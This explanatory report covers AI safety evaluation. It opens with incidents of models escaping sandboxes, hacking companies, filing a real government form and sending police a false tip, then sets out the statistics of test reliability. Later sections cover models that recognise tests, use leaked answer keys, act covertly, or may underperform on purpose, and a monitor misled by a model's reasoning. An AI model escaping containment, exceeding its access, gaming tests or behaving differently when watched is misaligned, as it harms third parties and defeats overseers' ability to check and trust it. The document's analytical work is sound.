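In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible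 harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

The incidents also disproved the hypothesis that Anthropic's other tests would reveal misbehaviour this serious before release, since those tests had not detected it. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

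Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to make sure the task can be solved. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, and a model that discovers this would have to guess what the testers want.

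On 9 October Anthropic went further and cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, after finding milder incidents in tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months later. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that Anthropic has also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline, so the information from the discontinued tests is lost.

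### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI first responded by pausing training for two weeks, as described earlier, and holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It restarted that run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI then extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff could let a suspicious run continue without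 showing that it was harmless. Under the new rule, a dangerous run could still last an hour after the system first detects a problem, but that is short compared with the days that the agents spent in Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and gave them an offline collection of web pages. This containment also failed on 20 September, when a model used a configuration error to get out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused this training again until 1 October.

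During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its strongest cybersecurity models, attack the research environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost all the outside connections that had remained for logging, authentication and similar purposes, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI says in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that such attacks are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead.

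Under the policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before outside release. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how the model tends to behave. It says the stricter requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more work.

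Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has described the wider effects only as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Fuller isolation would be more burdensome. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes an OpenAI security engineer who explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Before OpenAI's October announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.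 OpenAI reduced the burden by cutting off the models but leaving some outside connections for its own systems, and its agents found the weaknesses in those connections.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify broader access, but did not say what those safeguards would be. A developer that wants to restore access later would do better to write down now what evidence it will require, for the same reason it should define severe harm before a release.

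### Where the regress stops

To judge whether a sandbox will contain a model, a developer needs to know how good the model is at breaking out and how likely it is to try, which are among the things the test is supposed to measure. If every test needed an earlier test to show that it was safe, nobody could run the first one.

The solution is to start with a test that would do little harm even if every assumption about the model were wrong. A model that can only write text for a few supervised researchers can't break into a server, however skilled it is. Its answers give some evidence about whether to let it use simulated tools, which involve no real system because another language model writes the responses. Results from the simulated tools then help the developer decide whether to allow real tools in a sealed sandbox, and so on. Anthropic asks outside testers to follow a short version of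 this sequence. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Starting with weaker models helps for a similar reason, since their escape attempts are more likely to fail and easier to stop. But this gives little protection against a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's models reached the internet through an open connection, and in the July cases they broke into companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. An early version of an older model had already done similar damage in January. Limiting a model's permissions can fail in the same way, because the developer may be wrong about what access the model actually has.

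Testing a weaker model also reveals little about abilities it lacks. OpenAI's sandbox might have been adequate for agents that worked alone and could not find unknown flaws. Each step to a stronger model relies on extrapolation, which is less likely to fail badly if the step is small, though a new ability may still appear suddenly. The attacks by OpenAI's own agents have the same limit. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reported that OpenAI thinks future models might find weaknesses that today's have missed.

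Simulated tests are the safest step, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

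A developer that starts testing with real tools needs protections that still work if it misinterpreted the earlier tests. Several layers of protection are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the original Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Blocking the network connection would not have depended on that reasoning.

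## Working out how much a test result shows

Suppose a developer has run a test safely and the model did nothing harmful. As explained in the discussion of severe tests, this null result may be strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. The developer can calculate how strong the evidence would be before running the test, while there is still time to change the test.

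### The chance of passing by luck

A model that gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each prompt has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of giving no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred prompts on average therefore has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 prompts.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely, so the limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

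Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that none of their patients had died after keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or prompts. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

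That limit is not an estimate of the harm rate. Multiplying 0.57% by the two million conversations in the release hypothesis would predict about 11,500 harmful ones, although the test found none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when reused in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty instead. The same problem arises in drug safety, where regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

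The rule also shows how much testing a claim would need. The example hypothesis allowed one break-in per million conversations. To support that limit by sampling alone, the developer would need about three million test conversations without a break-in, which is more than the release stage would contain.

A test can also pass a model whose true harm rate is above the accepted limit (false certification). The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model passes a test with no harmful answers.

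| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

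If the accepted limit is a harm rate below one in 1,000, a model with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 will pass a test the size of AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. But seven of the eight are big enough for a harm rate of one in 100. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms and that critics who call them worthless have gone too far.

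Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most a test could feasibly use. That limit is debatable, since Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests covered 141,006 runs. Writing 100,000 prompts that differ enough to count as separate trials is probably harder than running them.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved its predecessor's 1% harm rate. With AdvBench the chance is only 23%, so a developer could easily miss a real change of that size in either direction.

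### What a clean result should do to a belief

False certification describes only how an unsafe model would do on the test. If a safe model would do nearly the same, passing is only weak evidence of which kind of model the developer has. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. For a clean result in *n* trials, with harm rates *p*ᵤ for an unsafe model and *p*ₛ for a safe one, the ratio is [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

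Kaur takes an unsafe rate of one in 1,000 and a safe rate of half that. Over 520 prompts, the unsafe model would pass 59% of the time and the safe one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Multiplying the odds that a model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. For someone who first thought the two kinds of model equally likely, a pass lowers the chance that this one is unsafe from 50% to 44%. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%.

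These ratios depend on what counts as safe, and a model with half the unsafe rate is hard to tell apart from an unsafe one. But comparing against a safer model would not help much. Even a comparison with a perfect model, which would pass every time, only lowers the ratio for the one-in-1,000 case to 0.59, the false certification probability.

A single failure is harder to interpret. The probability of exactly one harmful answer is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the likelihood ratio is *p*ᵤ/*p*ₛ multiplied by [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1). If the unsafe rate is double the safe rate in a 520-prompt test, the failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, but the 519 clean answers lower them. The next table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into the factor by which each outcome changes the odds.

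| Unsafe rate (safe rate is half) | Failures expected if unsafe | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 13.7 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 3.7 towards safe | 1.8 towards safe |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.03 towards safe | 1.95 towards unsafe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 1.003 towards safe | 1.99 towards unsafe |

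A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, meaning one with no failures, if an unsafe model's failure rate is below about one in 750. Above that rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence, because an unsafe model would probably have failed at least once. Kaur uses this to defend clean results, but the comparison is a little odd at high rates, because above about one in 375 even a single failure is evidence that the model is the safer kind. An unsafe model would be expected to fail more than once.

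All this concerns how often a model does harm. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can produce a certain output at all. If the testing procedure would wrongly report a success 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a reported success is 1/0.05, or 20, while a clean result on ordinary prompts leaves the odds almost unchanged. Kaur warns against treating the 20 and the 0.77 as measures of the same thing. The rate matters for rude replies, but one example of working instructions for a weapon may be enough to stop a release.

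### Skilled testers and positive controls

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to look for a rare harm, because even an unsafe model answers nearly all of them safely. A developer can learn more from a test that an unsafe model would probably fail. In Kaur's example, skilled attackers elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they find no harm, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Reaching the same ratio with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers, at the rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 used above.

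Two clean campaigns would bring the ratio down to 1/81, but only if the second uses different people or a new random start and carries nothing over from the first. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these formulas in their own favour is to count each prompt as a separate trial.

Automated search can help for the same reason. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to bound the probability that a model produces harmful text, which nobody can compute exactly because there are too many possible outputs. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, because well-trained models so rarely produce harmful text. Steering the model towards harmful text as it writes gives a higher bound that is still mathematically valid. A lower bound can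 show that a model is over the accepted limit, but it can't show that the model is under it.

The weak point in Kaur's illustration is the 90% figure, which a developer has to measure. It can do so by running the test on a positive control, a model that it knows has the dangerous capability. If testers cannot find the capability in that model, their failure to find it in a new one means little. Giving testers model versions with known safeguard weaknesses, as suggested earlier, provides a positive control for a safeguard test. Similarly, in medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading that a drug had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

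According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even if testers find the capability in all five of five controls, their true success rate could be as low as 55%, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. At a success rate of 55% instead of 90%, a campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 instead of one ninth.

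The developer must also estimate how often the procedure reports harm in an acceptable model, which Kaur thinks is harder. Assuming a high figure is the cautious choice, because it makes a clean result weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. A positive control is useful only if it resembles the model under test. If the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a control that shows its capability openly will make the testers seem better at detecting that capability than they are.

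### Why attack success rates mislead

Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response. This rate leaves out how often the same attacks would succeed against an acceptable model. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five clean campaigns are weaker evidence than one clean campaign in the illustration above. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe.

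Success rates are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and was counted as successful if its best attempt worked, while the second had only one attempt. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. The gap between the two scores may therefore be due more to how successes were counted than to how effective the attacks were.

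To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

Judges also introduce errors. In one worked example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and an automated judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. The requests may also be less harmful than their labels suggest. One collection included a request for tips on adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten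 prompts about political activities clearly asked for something against OpenAI's policy.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes independent trials, but benchmark writers often make many prompts from one template. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts made from each template and *ρ* is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. The divisor is 1 when those results are uncorrelated, so every prompt counts in full, and *m* when they are perfectly correlated, so each template counts as one prompt.

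With ten prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts. With 25 per family, the divisor is 3.4 and the 520 would count as about 153. By the rule of three, the upper limit after a clean result would rise from roughly 0.6% to 1.1% in the first case and 2% in the second. These figures are rough, and Kaur recommends that developers publish a figure from a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

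The correction can be much larger in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures a score's uncertainty, was about three times what the usual formula gave. Because this error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the error was nearly twice what the usual formula gave.

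Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual answers, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if all five answers to each were harmful.

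Developers could easily publish such details. Yet across nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one measurement of harm reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials. None of the documents gave the information about correlation that a reader would need to interpret the figures.

### From the test to real use

All of these calculations apply only to the kinds of input in the test. If a model is harmful only when someone writes in Zulu, and every test prompt is in English, the model will pass no matter how many English prompts the developer adds. The result puts no upper bound on harm among users who write in Zulu. A clean test supports a claim about harm after release only with an added assumption about how the test inputs relate to what users will write.

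A developer can state that assumption as a number. If no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, and the model responds to each kind the same way in both settings, then the harm rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. With *k* = 10, the limit of 0.57% from 520 clean answers becomes 5.7%. If users send a kind of input that the test left out, no value of *k* is large enough.

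Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, and a benchmark of attacks ought to look different from those, so the difference doesn't make the benchmarks bad tests of misuse. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to find out whether the benchmarks resemble them. Kaur could not find such a collection and considers it a higher priority than bigger benchmarks.

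The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report gives several reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to, for example because a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Some harms appear only in use. In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model can fail, and attackers have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

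The gap can make a model look better or worse than it is. Shortcuts inflate scores, which may make a model seem more capable of harm than it is. The study of warm models, however, found a danger that the benchmarks had missed. A developer therefore cannot correct for the gap just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

### The same questions in a different form

The form of a question can also change the result, even when its content stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions, each with and without a list of answers to choose from. The models answered each version both directly and through a set-up that combined several attempts, for a total of 4,400 results. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

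| What the questions tested | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Knowing facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without the list of answer choices, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on safety and about 9 points lower on general knowledge. The ranking of the models could also change. GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting pressure to agree when the questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best when they were open-ended. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers but a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the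 gap to the whole method of measurement and does not conclude that the models became safer.

This experiment followed a larger one about scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model to organise its work. Gringras registered the main plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One let it reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Both lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, split a question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the replies. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

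Much of that fall may have occurred because map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the parts when it split a multiple-choice question. Gringras restored the options in a further test of five models on two of the benchmarks. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Adding the options back also changed the instructions to each copy, so the test could not separate the effect of the missing options from that of poorer reasoning.

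The average also hid large differences between models. On the questions about resisting pressure to agree, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is too uncertain to justify basing a release decision on such a score.

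Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving that model out of the analysis reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on it. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, and Gringras did not test for catastrophic risks, so the exact figures may not carry over to today's release decisions. But a larger sample would not have removed the effect of the format. A developer that plans to release a model inside a scaffold needs to test it in that scaffold, with questions in the form that users will send.

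## Handling evaluations that cannot be repeated

Developers often can't check a surprising evaluation result by running the evaluation again. The questions may have leaked, the developer may have used the results to change the model, or the version that testers saw may no longer exist. Even if the test still runs, a second run may measure something different from the first. The table lists the main causes and the signs of each that a reader might find in logs or a system card.

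| Why the test can't be repeated | Sign in the record | What a second run would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The questions or answers leaked | The model names the benchmark, opens a page that contains the answers, or does much better on old questions than on new ones | Memory or skill at searching |
| The developer fixed the failures and reused the test | Earlier runs of the same test, with changes to the model after each | How well the fixes suit this test |
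| The model recognises the test | Remarks about being tested, or internal signs of recognition | Behaviour when the model thinks someone is watching |
| The developer altered or withdrew the version | Version names or dates that don't match, or a changelog | A different model |
| The testers lost access | An end date for access | Nothing, unless the developer restores access |
| The exercise costs too much | A single trial with few participants | New people, or the same people after practice |
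| The event is irreversible | Results only from simulations or milder events | Nothing, because the harm has already happened |

### Leaked questions

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well a model researches questions on the web. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model guessed this because the questions were unusually specific and combined many conditions. It then found the answer key and used it. A model can do this even if its training data contained none of the answers.

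*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases. Agents solving hacking puzzles found the hidden strings in blog posts, and web-browsing agents went to the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face. The score doesn't reveal any of this because the answers are correct, so evaluators have to look in the log for the search or the page visit.

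Leaked answers to a capabilities test make a model look more dangerous than it is. Leaked prompts from a refusal test can make a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on those prompts may have learned to refuse them and little else.

### Fixing the failures and testing again

Developers test many versions of a model before release, which makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions, and a developer tries 20 versions, all of them unsafe. If the results are independent, the chance that every version fails is 0.95^20, or 36%. A developer that releases the first version to pass therefore has a 64% chance of releasing an unsafe model.

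The number of attempts also changes how strongly a pass indicates safety to an outsider. Suppose a safe version would pass 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the developer tested one version once and it passed, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.05/0.9, or about 1/18, which is good evidence of safety. If the outsider knows only that at least one of 20 versions passed, and the versions are either all safe or all unsafe, the ratio is about 0.64, because at least one would pass about 64% of the time if all were unsafe and almost always if all were safe.

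Successive versions of a model usually share most of their training, so their results are not really independent. If all 20 versions would get the same result, the chance that an unsafe one passes stays at 5%. But fixing failures can make the problem worse than the calculation suggests. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts users might send, and always to the same ones. A test of 300 prompts will find about three of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse those three and changes nothing else, it will pass the second run but still respond harmfully to almost 1% of other prompts. Real fixes usually affect more than the prompts they were meant to fix, but the developer can't find out how much more by running the same test again.

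Machine-learning researchers have long had this problem with their own data. They train a model on one part of a dataset and measure its accuracy on another part, called the holdout set. The measurement is valid if the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that researchers rarely use a holdout set only once. They adjust settings in response to its scores, and entrants in competitions such as the ImageNet image-recognition contest used the same one many times. Statisticians have long faced the same danger. In a simulation by Freedman, an analyst picked the variables that looked significant, ran a regression on the same data, and found significant relationships although none existed.

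### Keeping a test back

The simplest protection is to have two tests. The developer uses one freely to find and fix failures, and keeps a held-out test away from training and tuning until it has a version it wants to release. The drawback is that good questions in the held-out test can't be used to improve the model. If the model fails, the developer will want to know why, but once it reads the failures and fixes them, the test is no longer held out.

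A developer can use a held-out test several times if it limits the number of uses in advance and makes each use stricter. The table shows how much stricter each use must be for a test that a model passes only if it gives no harmful answers. The last column gives the number of prompts that keeps the total chance of passing an unsafe version at or below 5%, assuming an unsafe version gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts.

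| Versions tested | Chance that at least one unsafe version passes, at 5% each | Chance to allow each version instead | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | About 3,000 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | About 4,600 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | About 5,300 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | About 6,000 |

Doubling the number of prompts may be feasible, but the stricter test also fails more models that are acceptable. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 prompts would pass a test of 3,000 prompts 22% of the time and a test of 6,000 only 5% of the time. The developer could allow a few harmful answers, but the test would then need still more prompts. Once the developer has used the test the allowed number of times, it must write a new one or hold the model back.

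The limits in the table hold even if the developer changes the model after each failure, provided that it learns only that the version failed and stops at the first pass. Before each test, the only results it can have received are failures, so it can't use them to find a version that happens to suit these prompts. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that if a developer receives *k* yes-or-no answers that could each go either way, 2^*k* sequences of answers are possible, and the bound on the chance of error grows by that factor. For 20 answers the factor is about a million, and the test in the table would need about 17,000 prompts. A developer that reads the failed conversations learns far more than it would from 20 yes-or-no answers, so in practice it loses the guarantee.

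Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst works freely with the training data but can access the holdout set only through a program. For each measure the analyst submits, such as a model's accuracy, the program compares the results on the two sets. It reports only that the results are close or, if they are far apart, returns a figure with carefully chosen random noise added. The analyst therefore learns too little about the holdout set to fit a model to it, even by accident.

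The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but it can give far fewer answers that reveal a mismatch. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to a related method that Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards.

With this method, a safety team can't see which prompts failed. The noise would also probably hide a harm that occurs once in thousands of answers, so the method is better suited to measuring more frequent behavior, such as how often a model refuses jailbreaks. The proof assumes that the holdout items are independent samples from the population of interest, which is hard to arrange when that population includes attacks not yet invented. Someone also has to keep the holdout set away from the developer's engineers, and an outside evaluator could do this more convincingly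 than a colleague.

### When the model recognises the test

A held-out test stops the developer from fitting the model to particular questions, but the model can still recognise a new question as a test by its style. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the resulting error the evaluation differential, which is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use.

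In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of ordinary use. If other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. One model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mixture of the two settings, both average one half. More runs would make that average more precise but wouldn't separate the models. An evaluator has to vary the setting deliberately and compare the results.

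In experiments published in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The training appeared to work, and it also made the models more aware of being in a test. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. This is good evidence that awareness caused part of the improvement. But even with that reasoning suppressed, a test differs from ordinary use in many ways, so the experiments don't establish how often the models would act covertly with real users.

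Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. Suppressing them increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Its ability to recognise tests therefore explained some of its good results, but some of the improvement was real.

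Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's internal states suggested it thought it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, but it complied. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of release.

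If a model can recognise tests, a second run can also measure something different from the first, even with identical prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in one trial out of ten, the measured rate is 9%. After more training it recognises the test in nine trials out of ten, and the measured rate falls to 1%. The problem seems mostly fixed because the second run mostly measured how the model behaves when it suspects a test. A user whose requests don't look like a test still has a 10% chance of encountering the misbehaviour.

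An informal experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who concluded from Fable 5.1 that such hints hardly matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative.

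Anthropic's sandbox tests pose the same problem on a larger scale. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being tested.

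In a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to get some idea of how much this recognition matters. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

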